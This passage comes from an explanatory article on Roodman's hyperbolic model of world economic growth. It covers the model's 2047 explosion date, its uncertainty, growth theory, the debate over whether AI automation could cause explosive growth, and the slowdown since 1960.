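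Ending the data in 2000 affects the median more than switching series does. Roodman's own data up to 2000 give a median of 2031, and adding the observations for 2010 and 2019 moves it sixteen years later, to 2047.

For population, B is 0.558, almost the same as for GWP, but the median explosion is 128 years later, with a standard error of 48 years. The dates differ because the fitted equations imply different growth rates today. For a population of 7.6 billion, the equation gives growth of about 1.2% a year, close to the actual 1.1% in 2019. For GWP of $73.6 trillion, it gives 7.1%, whereas GWP grew by 2.9% that year.

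GWP is population times income per head, so it can become infinite before population does only if income per head becomes infinite. The 2047 date therefore depends on explosive growth in income per head, which the model fits worst. Average income hardly changed for thousands of years and then rose very quickly, and a single hyperbola can match this only with a very high B. With B at 1.699, the median simulated history starting from the income level of 10,000 BCE reaches infinite income by 6822 BCE. French income per head, which Roodman uses to represent the frontier economy, gives 6674 BCE.

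Roodman expected the model to fit these series less well. His equation describes a feedback loop in which a society invests part of its output in producing more output. Income per head has no such loop of its own, because it is a ratio that also depends on how population responds. The poor fits are therefore not direct evidence against the GWP model, but they show that a single equation for total output can miss large differences between how population and income per head behave.

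### What plus or minus 16 years covers

Roodman gives the median explosion date as 2047, with a 95% confidence range of ±16 years (2031 to 2063), about twice the standard error of eight years. The range measures how precisely 35 uneven observations determine the median, if the equation is correct. It is not the period in which the explosion has a 95% chance of happening.

Luck alone could make the explosion come before or after the 2047 median. If the best-fit numbers are exact, Roodman's formula puts the explosion between about 2039 and 2059 on nine out of ten paths, and gives about an 8% chance of one by 2040. Uncertainty in those numbers widens the range. Roodman's chart of future paths includes both kinds of uncertainty, and *How Roodman's GWP model translates to TAI timelines*, a LessWrong post, uses it to estimate about a 20% chance that GWP will be close to infinite by 2040.

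That post also calculates that, on the median path, GWP would reach ten times its 2019 level around 2040, after doubling in the previous three years. On Cotra's definition, transformative AI would then arrive in about 2037, ten years before the explosion date. The post presents this as an exercise and recommends against using the model to predict transformative AI, partly because the projected explosion date has kept moving back for decades.

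The shocks and the imprecise estimates are both sources of uncertainty within one equation. Roodman says in a footnote his simulations don't include uncertainty about the correct structure of the model. The range therefore assumes, for example, that growth depends on a power of GWP, that B has been the same since 10,000 BCE, and that nothing except GWP affects expected growth.

The results suggest that this omission is serious. The medians from the four samples run from 2041 to 2073, a 32-year spread that is as wide as the 95% range for the preferred sample. The version with annual data from 10,000 BCE has a 95% range from about 2045 to 2101. All four versions use the same equation. Other equations would add to the spread, and some, such as Lee's double exponential, never reach infinity.

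The assumption that only GWP matters has a particularly large effect on the date. The model starts from growth of 7.1% in 2019, more than twice the actual rate, because that is what the long-run relationship gives for an economy of that size. Recent growth affects the estimates of B and s, as all the other observations do, but the projection doesn't start from it. In effect, the model treats the slow growth of recent decades as bad luck and projects an immediate return to 7.1%. Someone who thinks recent growth helps predict the next few years should expect a later date, even if they accept that B is 0.55.

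### An explosion that is certain only in the model

Starting from 2019, the preferred fit gives a probability of about 10^−69 that output never explodes. Roodman bases the phrase "all but inevitable" in his abstract on this figure.

The number is so small because the model avoids an explosion only if depreciation outweighs growth. With the fitted values, this happens only when GWP is below about $69 million a year. Random shocks would have to shrink the economy roughly a million-fold, until its output was no more than that of 170,000 people living at subsistence. Smaller shocks would only delay the explosion. Halving GWP in 2019, for example, would have pushed the median explosion date back by about 13 years, but growth would still have risen with the size of the economy afterwards.

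An explosion could be avoided in many other ways. For example, growth could stop rising with size because people choose to have fewer children, new ideas become harder to find, or natural resources run short. In Roodman's equation, this would mean a change in B or s, but the equation keeps both constant. The model therefore gives these possibilities zero probability, and the 10^−69 figure doesn't reflect any estimate of how likely they are.

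The exact probability also means very little. The estimated rate of depreciation is 0.003% a year, with a standard error almost four times as large. Raising the rate by two standard errors and changing nothing else brings the probability to about 10^−47. Across the four samples, the probability varies by 110 powers of ten.

The fit that begins in 1 million BCE with annual modern data shows more clearly why such probabilities shouldn't be taken literally. Starting from the tiny economy of that time, it gives a 97.8% chance that output never takes off, and output takes off in only one of the 99 histories that Roodman plotted. He suggests two explanations for why civilisation looks so unlikely on this fit. People can only look back on a history in which they survived, which may well be an unusual one. Or the model may be substantially incomplete, "which surely it is". Removing three early observations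 and most of the annual ones gives the preferred fit, which starts in 10,000 BCE and makes an explosion almost certain from the beginning.

The real-world probability of explosive growth depends on both the model's answer and the probability that the model is right. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that this equation will keep describing the world economy until growth becomes explosive. The model then contributes ten percentage points to their probability of explosive growth this century, and it would contribute almost exactly the same if the chance of avoiding an explosion were one in a thousand instead of 10^−69. The rest of their estimate depends on what they expect if the equation fails, which Roodman's fit cannot help them predict.

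Considering only the historical data, Davidson gives some weight to the accelerating trend in GWP and some to the steady growth of income per head in the frontier economy, though he attaches no numbers. He gives steady growth more weight for the near future, because the data behind it are more recent and of better quality, and gives acceleration increasing weight over longer periods. The median date of 2047 is only about twenty years away, so on his approach the recent record of steady growth should count heavily against it, but much less against explosive growth in the second half of the century.

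## Curve fits and causes

A curve can fit the past closely without explaining it. Roodman raised this problem himself in June 2020, drawing a comparison with a widely followed model of COVID-19 in the United States from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME). IHME researchers took a hump-shaped curve from the outbreaks in Wuhan and Italy, matched the early part to American data and projected the rest. Critics objected that the model contained nothing about how the virus spreads between people. It could be right only if the American outbreak resembled the earlier ones, and it couldn't show what would happen if people behaved differently.

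A causal forecast starts from the process that produces growth, so it no longer applies if that process stops. Roodman argues that his curve has some claim to be causal because his equation is a special case of the Solow-Swan model. But it is a special case only if a share of output goes into increasing every input to production. The textbook version of the model assumes instead that technology and the number of workers grow at rates set outside the model. So the curve has a causal basis only if more output leads to more technology and more labour.

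### Ideas that everyone can use at once

Two factories can use the same design at the same time, but not the same machine. Paul Romer built this property of ideas into growth theory in 1990. One of his examples was iron oxide, which people once used only as a pigment and later put on plastic tape to record video. The material hadn't changed, and anyone who knew the newer recipe could use it without preventing others from doing so.

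Suppose a country doubles its workers, buildings and machines but keeps the same technology. It could copy every workplace without any new ideas, so output would double. If technology also doubles, each workplace produces twice as much and output quadruples.

Roodman illustrates this with a small example. An economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, human capital (skills) and technology, and produces one unit of output a year. Over a generation, reinvestment adds one unit to each input. Ordinary inputs and technology have both doubled, so output is 2 × 2 = 4. The next generation has four times as much to reinvest, so each input grows by four units, from 2 to 6. Each has tripled, so output rises ninefold, to 36. The table continues his arithmetic for one more generation and adds a version in which technology never improves.

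| Generation | Each input | Output | Output if technology stays at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 36 | 4 |
| 3 | 42 | 1,764 | 8 |

Without better technology, output doubles every generation, which is exponential growth. With it, output rises fourfold, then ninefold, then 49-fold.

The same reasoning leads to the hyperbolic equation. Let x be the amount of each input and let output y be x^r, so that doubling all the inputs multiplies output by 2^r. If each input grows every year by a share s of output, then

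growth rate = r·s·y^(1 − 1/r)

and the scale effect B is 1 − 1/r. In Roodman's example r is 2, which makes B 0.5. That is close to his estimate of 0.55, but the match is weak evidence, since he chose the numbers for easy arithmetic and the example assumes that research never gets harder. The sign is more informative. Growth speeds up if r is above 1, stays constant if r is exactly 1 and slows down if r is below 1.

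Only inputs that grow when output grows, which Davidson calls accumulable, count towards r. Until about 1880, people were one of these inputs because more food supported more people, and this kept the ideas feedback loop going.

Some evidence besides the curve supports this loop. In 1993 Kremer compared five regions that had developed in isolation, and found that their ranking by technology in 1500 exactly matched their ranking by population in 10,000 BCE. Two random rankings of five regions would match one time in 120. But Davidson notes that there are other explanations. For example, Eurasia may have had better plants and animals to domesticate than Australia, and that alone could have brought farming to Eurasia sooner.

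### Where steady growth comes from

Robert Solow's model from the 1950s produces steady growth because it assumes that technology improves at a constant rate, such as 1% a year, whatever happens in the rest of the economy. Roodman compares this constant rate to a dragging anchor that limits a ship's speed without stopping it. Solow was being modest, since he didn't claim to know where technology comes from. But his assumption also implies that getting richer has no effect on how fast a society innovates, although richer societies generally spend more on research.

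When Roodman lets output pay for technology and labour as well as capital, his model no longer produces steady growth. The inputs either explode or dwindle towards zero, and under broadly plausible assumptions they explode. This can happen even when ideas get harder to find. For instance, each improvement in computer chips costs more than the last, but the world also has more to spend on it.

In an illustrative case, capital has an exponent of 1/3 and labour an exponent of 2/3, roughly their shares of income. Technology rises only with the cube root of all the research ever done, so doubling technology takes eight times as much research. Research then contributes 1/3 to r.

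| Inputs that grow with output | r | B |
|---|---|---|
| Technology, capital and people | 1/3 + 1/3 + 2/3 = 4/3 | 0.25 |
| Technology and capital only | 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3 | −0.5 |
| Technology, and capital that can do all human work | 1/3 + 1 = 4/3 | 0.25 |

When people are accumulable, r stays above 1 however hard research becomes, because capital and labour together contribute 1 and technology adds to that. Harder research lowers B and delays the explosion, but can't prevent it as long as more research still produces some progress.

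Rich countries have been in the middle row since the demographic transition. Growth there fades unless something outside the loop, such as a growing population, keeps it going. With these numbers, population growth of 1% a year sustains growth of 2% in output and 1% in output per person. Economists call such models semi-endogenous. Davidson thinks it about 75% likely that population growth ultimately explains the steady growth of recent generations. If so, income growth should slow this century along with population growth.

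If population isn't growing, steady growth requires r to be exactly 1, and nothing in most of these models keeps it there. Jakub Growiec proved in 2007 that a wide class of growth models needs some such exact condition. In 2020 Pietro Peretto avoided this problem with a model in which new firms keep entering the market and spread research money more thinly, at just the rate that keeps growth steady. This makes Davidson slightly more inclined to expect exponential growth. But the model also implies that the number of firms grows faster than the population, while many real markets have become concentrated in a few firms.

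Steady growth is hard to explain, which is as much a reason to doubt growth models as to doubt that growth will stay steady. American output per person has kept growing steadily, whether or not anyone has a satisfying theory of why.

### When machines can do the work

Davidson's first argument for explosive growth is that machines could replace people in the feedback loop that operated before 1880, when more output led to more workers. He imagines Google announcing a robot tomorrow that can do any human job for less money. More output could then lead to more robot workers, and growth should accelerate again.

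According to Davidson, Roodman's fitted model gives 2043 as the median first year of growth above 30%, with an 80% range of 2034 to 2065. Davidson doesn't trust such predictions by default, because the model assumes that more output leads to more people. AI that could replace human workers would make that assumption realistic again and the prediction of accelerating growth credible. But the timing would then depend on when such AI arrived, and GWP figures contain no information about that.

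His second argument doesn't depend on the ancient data. He takes models that economists designed for the past century and changes one number, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, which measures how easily one can replace the other. If it is below 1, extra capital becomes less and less useful without people to operate it. For example, handing out extra laptops eventually achieves nothing because nobody is left to use them. If it is above 1, enough capital can replace any worker, and growth becomes explosive in many of the models.

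Trammell and Korinek (2023) reviewed models of this kind in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* and found that automating production would be enough to raise growth dramatically, even if people still did all the research. In the simplest case, output is A × K, where K is the number of machines and A is how many new machines each one can build in a year. If A stays constant, growth is exponential but can be very fast. If A rises, the machines might double in number one year and triple the next. The effects of automating research alone are less certain, because research may run into limits that extra researchers can't remove.

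Natural resources would slow this growth, but perhaps not by much. In Trammell and Korinek's model, output eventually grows 20 times as fast as technology if land and other fixed resources receive 5% of income and machines receive practically all the rest. If human labour is still needed and capital receives a third of income, output grows 1.5 times as fast as technology.

The theory therefore gives good reason to expect faster growth if machines can replace people in everything. How soon growth would become explosive is much less clear. With a B of 0.25, as in the illustration, an economy growing at 3% a year would take 133 years to reach infinite output, and one growing at 10% would take 40. The timing depends heavily on what the machines can do and how cheaply they can be copied and run.

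Davidson concludes that explosive growth by 2100 is "plausible but far from certain". He thinks there is a more than 30% chance that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time, and a more than one-in-three chance of explosive growth if it does, so the overall probability is more than 10%. He also makes a third argument, based on ignorance about what drives growth. In a 2023 review for Epoch, a research group, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu likewise judged explosive growth plausible if AI could broadly replace human labour, but thought high confidence was not justified.

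Economists surveyed about growth up to 2100 did not expect explosive growth. All of them thought it 90% likely that growth in output per person would average less than 5% a year, and their mean forecast was 2.1%. But Davidson points out that the survey showed them growth rates only for the twentieth century and did not tell them how advanced AI might affect growth.

### The tasks that hold everything else up

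Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University who reviewed Davidson's report, considers 30% growth "very unlikely". He doubts the inference from earlier tenfold increases in the growth rate to another one, because the ratio depends heavily on which ancient rate one starts from. If one starts from 0.03% instead of 0.3%, growth has risen a hundredfold, which would make 300% growth just as plausible. The change in percentage points is more reliable. Growth has risen by about three points, and nobody has ever seen it rise by 30.

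Davidson concedes that the ratio is sensitive, but replies that a sceptic in 1600 could have ruled out 3% growth in the same way, since growth had risen by only about 0.3 points by then. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks 30% growth is absurd, but it doesn't give a reason to expect growth that fast.

Bottlenecks are a more serious objection. As some things become cheap to produce, people spend a growing share of their income on whatever is still expensive, a pattern known as Baumol's cost disease. Benjamin Jones cites an Illinois farmer who harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours in 2018 with a single combine. But agriculture has shrunk from about half of GDP to a couple of per cent, so even progress like this now barely affects the total. Computing power per dollar has improved by more than 30% a year, while American productivity growth has, if anything, slowed.

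Suppose people spend equal amounts on two products, and productivity grows by 40% a year in one and 2% in the other. Average productivity growth starts at 21%. The first product gets cheaper relative to the second, and unless people buy vastly more of it, its share of spending shrinks and the average falls towards 2%. People may also choose to work less as they get richer, as they have in the past, although this would matter less if machines did most of the work.

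Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, give a formula for how much a bottleneck matters. (This is Charles Jones, not Benjamin.) Suppose that tasks accounting for a share a of the economy become infinitely productive, while output from all the other tasks stays the same. Total output is then multiplied by

(1/(1 − a))^(σ/(1 − σ))

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. When σ is 0.5, the economy works like a journey with two legs of an hour each, where making one leg instant only doubles the average speed. The table applies the formula to other cases.

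| Share of the economy automated | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.04 times |
| One third (cognitive work) | 1.19 times | 1.5 times | 2.25 times |
| Half | 1.35 times | 2 times | 4 times |
| 95% | 3.6 times | 20 times | 400 times |

Benjamin Jones and Davidson disagreed about how much income would rise if AI became infinitely productive in half of all tasks. Jones calculated a 50% gain, while Davidson calculated a fourfold gain with a σ of 2/3. The formula gives Jones's answer if σ is about 0.37. At 30% growth a year, Davidson's threshold for explosive growth, a 50% gain would take about a year and a half and a fourfold gain just over five years. Explosive growth could therefore occur under either estimate, but it could not last for decades while the other half of the tasks hold output back.

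The formula probably understates the gains, because it doesn't let displaced workers do anything else. In an economy that ran on labour alone, workers from the automated half could move to the other half. If they were equally good at the work there, that half's output would double, and so would total output. The total would then rise to three times its original level instead of 1.5 times, or to eight times instead of four.

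Davidson also thinks AI could get around some of the bottlenecks. It could coach factory workers and plumbers in real time, direct robots, or develop life-extending treatments, for which people would pay a great deal. If everyone could consume as much as people who now spend $1 million a year, average consumption would rise about a hundredfold without any new kinds of goods. Benjamin Jones replies that poor countries already fail to adopt existing technology because of corruption, conflict and bad government, and that it is unclear how AI would solve those problems. He also expects doctors, lawyers and public-sector unions to resist being replaced. Davidson answers that a single region that allowed full automation could outgrow the rest until others copied it or it dominated the world economy.

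They came closest to agreeing on how long rapid growth could last. Benjamin Jones finds a decade of 30% annual growth more plausible than a century of it. A century at that rate would make people about 250 billion times richer.

Research has bottlenecks of its own. Jones notes that if an AI needed a larger particle collider to test its theory, everyone would have to wait for someone to build it. Benjamin Jones (2025) later modelled such bottlenecks in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, where AI's effect on a field depends on the share of research tasks it can do, how well it does them and how much the remaining tasks hold up progress. If machines account for 20% of a laboratory's spending, making them 10% more productive speeds up research by only about 2%. As machines improve at a fixed set of tasks, their share of spending falls, so each further improvement helps less.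 Automating more tasks raises that share, which makes further improvements more useful.

### Signs of an approaching explosion

If capital were beginning to replace labour on the scale these models require, productivity growth should start to rise, along with the share of income that goes to owners of capital. In a 2021 paper, the economist William Nordhaus looked for signs of an approaching singularity, meaning runaway growth, and didn't find them. Davidson accepts this as a reason to doubt that explosive growth would come within about twenty years of his report, but thinks it is only weak evidence about the rest of the century.

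Nordhaus modelled AI that replaces people in producing goods and services, with the rate of technological progress set outside the model. His tests are therefore most relevant to Davidson's second argument. They would be less likely to detect a feedback loop that began within AI research, because its first effects might barely show in national accounts.

Simulations by Jones and Tonetti suggest that such tests can't predict growth far ahead. In their main scenario, growth accelerates for decades while capital's share of income stays close to its current level, so a stable share doesn't rule out acceleration. Jones and Tonetti also compare a future in which machines eventually do every task with one in which 3% of tasks always need people. The two growth paths look the same for about 75 years. After that, growth explodes in the first and slows in the second towards 0.5% a year, the rate at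 which people improve at the remaining tasks.

### Models from 2025 and 2026

Most recent models imply that full automation could lead to explosive growth, but their estimates of how long it would take differ enormously. Jones and Tonetti try to estimate the timing from the record of past automation. They estimate that if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, at least 87% of their productivity growth since then would not have happened. Automation has helped mainly by moving tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve at least three percentage points a year faster.

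If AI continues this pattern, growth rises only from 2% to about 2.5% a year by 2075. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth reaches almost 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite around 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. In this second case, the simple formula from the hyperbolic equation would predict an explosion in 23 years, but it takes about 40 in the simulation because the tasks people still do slow growth.

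In the slow scenario, feedback strength equals 0.95. A value above 1 would eventually produce an explosion, while 0.95 gives steady growth of 19% a year in the very distant future. Small changes to the inputs could therefore reverse the long-run prediction, though they would make little difference for decades. The inputs are also uncertain. Jones and Tonetti measured past automation by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over and when. If the true rate of automation was half the reported rate, their minimum estimate of how much faster machines improve than people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

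Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that people would have to automate the vast majority of these weak links before growth could accelerate much. Computers can invert a matrix almost instantly, for example, but a person still has to choose which one. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post, argues that automation will happen sooner than Jones expects. It gives the 2040 growth rate in his fastest scenario as 13% and predicts at least 30% instead.

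Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) get a much faster result in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* In their simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of tasks in other sectors produces a singularity within six years. Progress in one field of research speeds up progress in others, and higher output pays for more research. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* explains that growth explodes if each dollar spent on running AI ultimately brings in more than a dollar of output. Bottlenecks don't change the result as long as automation spreads quickly enough.

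*Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a paper on AI and research, contrasts this model with those that emphasise weak links. The disagreement is largely about speed. Jones and Tonetti base their estimates on how businesses automated tasks over the past seventy years, while Davidson and colleagues use recent trends in AI progress. The first approach could badly underestimate a technology that can learn almost any task, and the second could overestimate how quickly progress in software spreads to hospitals and building sites. Economic history can't settle this, because no economy has ever automated most of its research.

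Because the six-year result begins with software, it matters whether AI research could keep accelerating by itself. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the chance of acceleration at about 50% if AI improves only its own software, 65% if it improves only chip technology and 80% if it only expands chip production. The usual test for software is whether algorithms have improved faster than the research effort behind them has grown. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that even if they have, limits on how much research can happen at the same time could delay an explosion.

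*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) applies the old theory of population and ideas to AI systems. More efficient software lets a company run more AI researchers on the same chips, which has the same role as population growth among human researchers. In this model, making each AI researcher more capable without increasing their number can't sustain exponential growth, because ideas keep getting harder to find. Progress slows down unless efficiency doubles at least once for every doubling of accumulated research effort.

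## The slower growth since 1960

Roodman notes that world population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved. GWP growth stopped speeding up at about the same time. It averaged about 4.8% a year from 1950 to 1970 and about 3.5% a year from 1970 to 2019. The economy grew more than fivefold in the second period, so if growth were hyperbolic, the growth rate should have risen substantially too. The slowdown is the main difficulty for premise 3, which holds that recent steady growth doesn't show that the long acceleration is over.

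### How far growth fell behind

The table compares actual growth with the rate that Roodman's preferred fit gives for an economy of each size. Roodman did not make this comparison himself, and it leaves out shocks and depreciation. The 1970 figure for GWP is calculated from Davidson's estimate that the economy grew 5.4-fold over the next fifty years.

| Year | GWP (trillions of 1990 dollars) | Growth rate from the fitted equation | Actual growth | Explosion date implied by GWP |
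|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 5.3 | 1.7% | 4.8% a year to 1970 | 2058 |
| 1970 | 13.6 | 2.8% | 3.4% a year to 2000 | 2034 |
| 2000 | 36.8 | 4.9% | 3.7% a year to 2019 | 2037 |
| 2019 | 73.6 | 7.1% | 2.9% in that year | 2044 |

The post-war boom was far faster than the equation gives for an economy of that size, and it brought the implied explosion date forward by 24 years. Part of what followed was a return from unusually fast growth. Actual growth didn't drop below the equation's rate until about 1980. Since then the gap has widened, because the equation's rate keeps rising with GWP and actual growth doesn't. The implied date has slipped back by ten years since 1970. (The last date in the table is a little earlier than the published median of 2047 mainly because the shocks are missing.)

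The formula for a smooth hyperbola, which also leaves out shocks and depreciation, shows the same mismatch. Under that formula, an explosion in 2047 would require growth of about 6.5% in 2019, roughly twice the actual rate.

The fitted equation projects from the size of the economy alone, so it would give the same explosion date for two worlds with a GWP of $73.6 trillion, even if one were growing at 1% a year and the other at 6%.

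Roodman also measured the shortfall by testing the model on each observation from 1600 to 2019. He fitted it only to earlier data, simulated many paths forward and noted the percentile at which actual GWP fell. The fourteen percentiles came in runs of high and low values, though they should be spread evenly if the model is right. GWP was at the 95th percentile in 1820 and above the 90th in 1870 and 1913. All four observations since 1990 were low, and Davidson puts them between the 20th and 30th percentiles. Roodman's fit to the whole series has a similar run, with the percentile falling steadily from 1960.

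Four low results in a row are weak evidence against the model. If the model were right and the results were independent, there would be roughly a one in eight chance that fourteen points would include four in a row all in the top 30% or all in the bottom 30%. The chance of three in a row all in the top tenth or all in the bottom tenth would be about one in fifty, so by this test the industrial revolution fits the model worse than the slowdown does.

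The test is also lenient for recent decades. The model allows for such large shocks that a decade of growth at half the expected rate counts as only moderately bad luck. Bad luck could explain one slow decade, but it is a poor explanation for several decades of slow, steady growth.

### The case for a pause

Roodman does not rule out that the slowdown is "merely a century-scale pause". He points out that earlier slowdowns each ended in a burst of innovation, such as the European Enlightenment.

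In his view, the best candidate explanation for steady growth is Charles Jones's proposal that it comes from population growth. But as Roodman notes, American population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, and growth in income per person did not slow to match. Without a better theory, he finds it equally hard to rule out that steady growth is a temporary deviation and that it is a transition to slower growth.

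The record of the richest countries makes it harder to believe that the slowdown is only a pause. World output can't accelerate for long unless the frontier economy does too, because countries that are catching up eventually run out of technology to copy. Davidson points out that when Roodman fitted his model to French income per head, every observation after 1870 fell below the predicted median, and most were between the 20th and 35th percentiles.

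Frontier countries also made changes that should have raised growth. They spent a rising share of their income on research, and the United States opened skilled jobs to women and people of colour. Davidson cites an estimate that this better use of talent accounts for 20–40% of the growth in American output per person over about sixty years. Such a gain can happen only once, so the underlying trend may be weaker than the steady 2% growth suggests.

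Someone who believes in a pause could reply that frontier progress comes in spurts. Some inventions unlock many others, and then progress slows until the next such invention. In the meantime, catch-up growth in poorer countries could keep world growth on its curve. Davidson finds this possible but thinks it would be a surprising coincidence if catch-up growth offset the frontier slowdowns so closely. And if frontier progress is that uneven, nobody can say whether or when the next spurt will come.

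### The demographic transition

Davidson prefers the explanation that the demographic transition broke the ideas feedback loop. He dates the transition to about 1880, when fertility began to fall in countries such as Britain, France, the Netherlands and the United States even as incomes rose. He thinks the loop will stay broken unless something new can substitute for extra people.

Other accounts give the same cause but date the break to about 1960. The two dates are compatible because the earlier one describes the frontier and the later one describes the world. Davidson sees clear acceleration in US, English and French output in data that start in 1700 or 1800, but very little in data that start in 1900. World growth kept accelerating for longer because most countries went through the transition later and many were also catching up. World population growth did not peak until 1968.

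This explanation fits the timing well. If acceleration depended on output producing more people, it should have stopped soon after that link broke, and at the frontier it did. However, economists developed the theory already knowing that growth had levelled off, so the fit is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

Research may also have become harder, which could have ended the acceleration without any change in fertility. Davidson concludes that fertility mattered more, because in most of the models he examines, fertility determines whether growth accelerates under a wide range of assumptions about research.

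But a simplified version of Roodman's model gives a less convenient answer. The table uses r, which measures feedback strength in the earlier growth equations. Growth accelerates if r is above 1. Capital has an exponent of 0.4 and labour has an exponent of 0.5. The values of r come from combining Davidson's conditions for accelerating growth with three estimates of how quickly research gets harder.

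| Data behind the estimate | r if output produces more people | r if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| World output since 10,000 BCE | 2.15 | 1.65 |
| World output since 1000 CE | 1.33 | 0.83 |
| American research in the twentieth century | 1.15 | 0.65 |

The first row uses the estimate from the fit that produced the 2047 date. With that estimate, removing population from the feedback loop would have weakened the acceleration but not ended it. B would have fallen from about 0.53 to 0.39, and the growth rate would still have risen by 31% with each doubling of output. The demographic transition could have stopped the acceleration only if research was also harder than the long record implies, as in the other two rows.

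Davidson thinks the long-run estimate may be too optimistic because it includes one-off improvements, such as better institutions for research. That is plausible, but his explanation of the slowdown then requires replacing one of the numbers behind the curve, so someone who accepts the explanation can't also keep the original curve and treat the past century as just an interruption.

### Population after the hyperbola

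The break is easier to see in population figures, which don't require estimates of ancient incomes. In *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, Yakovenko (2025) updated von Foerster's analysis with data up to 2023 and plotted 1 divided by population against calendar time. On this chart, a hyperbola with a B of 1 is a straight line that falls to zero in the explosion year. This avoids the weakness of the charts with a scale of years remaining, which require choosing that year before drawing the axis.

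From about 1800 to 2000, the points lie close to a line that reaches zero in 2030, only four years after von Foerster's date. After 2000 they bend away from it. This is consistent with population growth having peaked more than thirty years earlier. On Yakovenko's hyperbola, the growth rate is 1 divided by the number of years left until 2030. That was 1.6% in 1968, less than the actual 2.1%, but by 2000 it was 3.3%, far above any recorded rate. Population is the result of all past growth, so it stays close to the old curve for decades after growth begins to slow. A slowdown is hard to see in a chart of GWP for the same reason.

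Yakovenko then replaces the hyperbola with a formula that never reaches infinity:

1/N = √((2030 − t)² + 32²)/C

Here N is population, t is the year and C is 263 billion person-years. Centuries before 2030, the 32 makes almost no difference, and the formula gives nearly the same values as the old hyperbola. Near 2030 the 32 dominates. Population peaks in that year at C/32, or about 8.2 billion, and then falls as quickly as it rose. By 2062 it is back to 5.8 billion, the formula's value for 1998.

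The departure from the hyperbola is well established, but the peak is not. Yakovenko borrowed the formula from physics, and it contains no information about births, deaths or ages. Because it is symmetrical, it must put the peak in the same year as the explosion it replaces. In 1996 Sergei Kapitza proposed another formula, in which population levels off and never falls. Yakovenko rejects it because it has the number of people added each year peaking around 2030, and that number has already started to fall. This is a good reason to reject it, but many curves besides Yakovenko's could fit the recent data.

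The predicted maximum is also very close to the present population. The World Bank put the population at 8.06 billion in 2023, and growth of 0.9% a year would take it past Yakovenko's more exact maximum of 8.23 billion in less than two and a half years.

In Yakovenko's fit, population, one of the two components of GWP, has left a hyperbola that it followed closely for two centuries. He does not model economic output, so the fit can't show that GWP has left its own curve for good. For GWP to return to its curve while population grows slowly, income per person has to make up the whole difference.

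### Sixty years or three doublings

How strongly the steady growth since 1960 counts against the curve depends on how one measures that period's share of the record. It covers about 0.5% of the years since 10,000 BCE, but it includes about three of the roughly fifteen and a half doublings of GWP over that time, or about a fifth.

Davidson thinks both measures matter and uses them to compare the recent slowdown with earlier ones. He counts any period in which growth didn't accelerate as a slowdown, even if growth didn't fall. The last column converts his figures into doublings.

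| Slowdown | Length | Growth in output | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| World, 200 BCE–1000 CE | 1,200 years | 1.7-fold | 0.8 |
| World, 1200–1400 | 200 years | none | 0 |
| World, 1970–2020 | 50 years | 5.4-fold | 2.4 |
| Frontier, since about 1900 | 120 years | 10- to 15-fold | 3.3 to 3.9 |

The case for measuring slowdowns in years is that plagues and bad rulers last about as long whether the economy is growing quickly or slowly. By that measure, half a century without acceleration would be unremarkable, since the world has recovered from much longer slowdowns.

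In the hyperbolic equation, each doubling of output should raise the growth rate by the same proportion, however long the doubling takes. This is the reason to count doublings rather than years when testing the equation. Output rose by only a quarter between 10,000 and 5000 BCE, so even perfectly steady growth over that period would have been weak evidence against the equation. Output has doubled three times since 1960, which should have roughly tripled the growth rate, but the rate hasn't risen at all.

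Anyone who trusts the equation enough to project it forward should therefore count doublings, and the recent record looks worst by that measure. Counting years makes the slowdown look minor, but it relies on causes of growth that the equation leaves out. A single cause, such as falling fertility, could have affected all three doublings, so they are not independent tests. They are good evidence that something changed, but much weaker evidence about how long the change will last.

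Davidson built a simple alternative to Roodman's model that shows how much this choice matters. He divides history into periods in which GWP grew by 60% and calculates the ratio of each period's growth rate to that of the period before. He then projects forward by multiplying the recent growth rate by a ratio drawn at random from the historical ones, and repeating. Because the growth rate historically rose by about 40% on average with each doubling of GWP, his projection still accelerates, but it starts from actual growth rather than 7%.

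This change alone moves the median first year of explosive growth from 2043 to 2082, with an 80% range from 2035 to 2870. Davidson can also give older data less weight by applying a discount for each halving of GWP. With his preferred discount of 10%, data from 1820 count about half as much as data from 2000, and the median moves to 2093. With a discount of 30%, data from 1820 count only 5% as much, and the median moves 190 years later. He considers a discount of 20% or more unreasonable, because the last fifty years would then dominate a forecast that looks much further ahead. Growth accelerates in the long run even with steep discounts, so the choice of discount mainly affects when explosive growth begins.

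He also tried dropping the oldest data from Roodman's model. The model still gives explosive growth by 2100 a probability above 50% if the series starts in 1300 or earlier, but not if it starts in 1600. The case for explosive growth this century therefore depends on some data from before the industrial revolution, though not on figures from the Stone Age.

Davidson thinks Roodman's dates are too early and his own are probably too late, since growth might partly return to its old trend. His preferred settings give a 10% chance of explosive growth by 2036 and a 15% chance that it never happens. He doesn't take the exact numbers seriously, but the delay of several decades persists across a wide range of settings.

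### What happens to the date

None of these projections uses the demographic explanation. If that explanation is right, growth should accelerate again only when something restores the loop. Davidson mentions artificial wombs and software copies of human brains as possible routes, but he considers only AI in detail.

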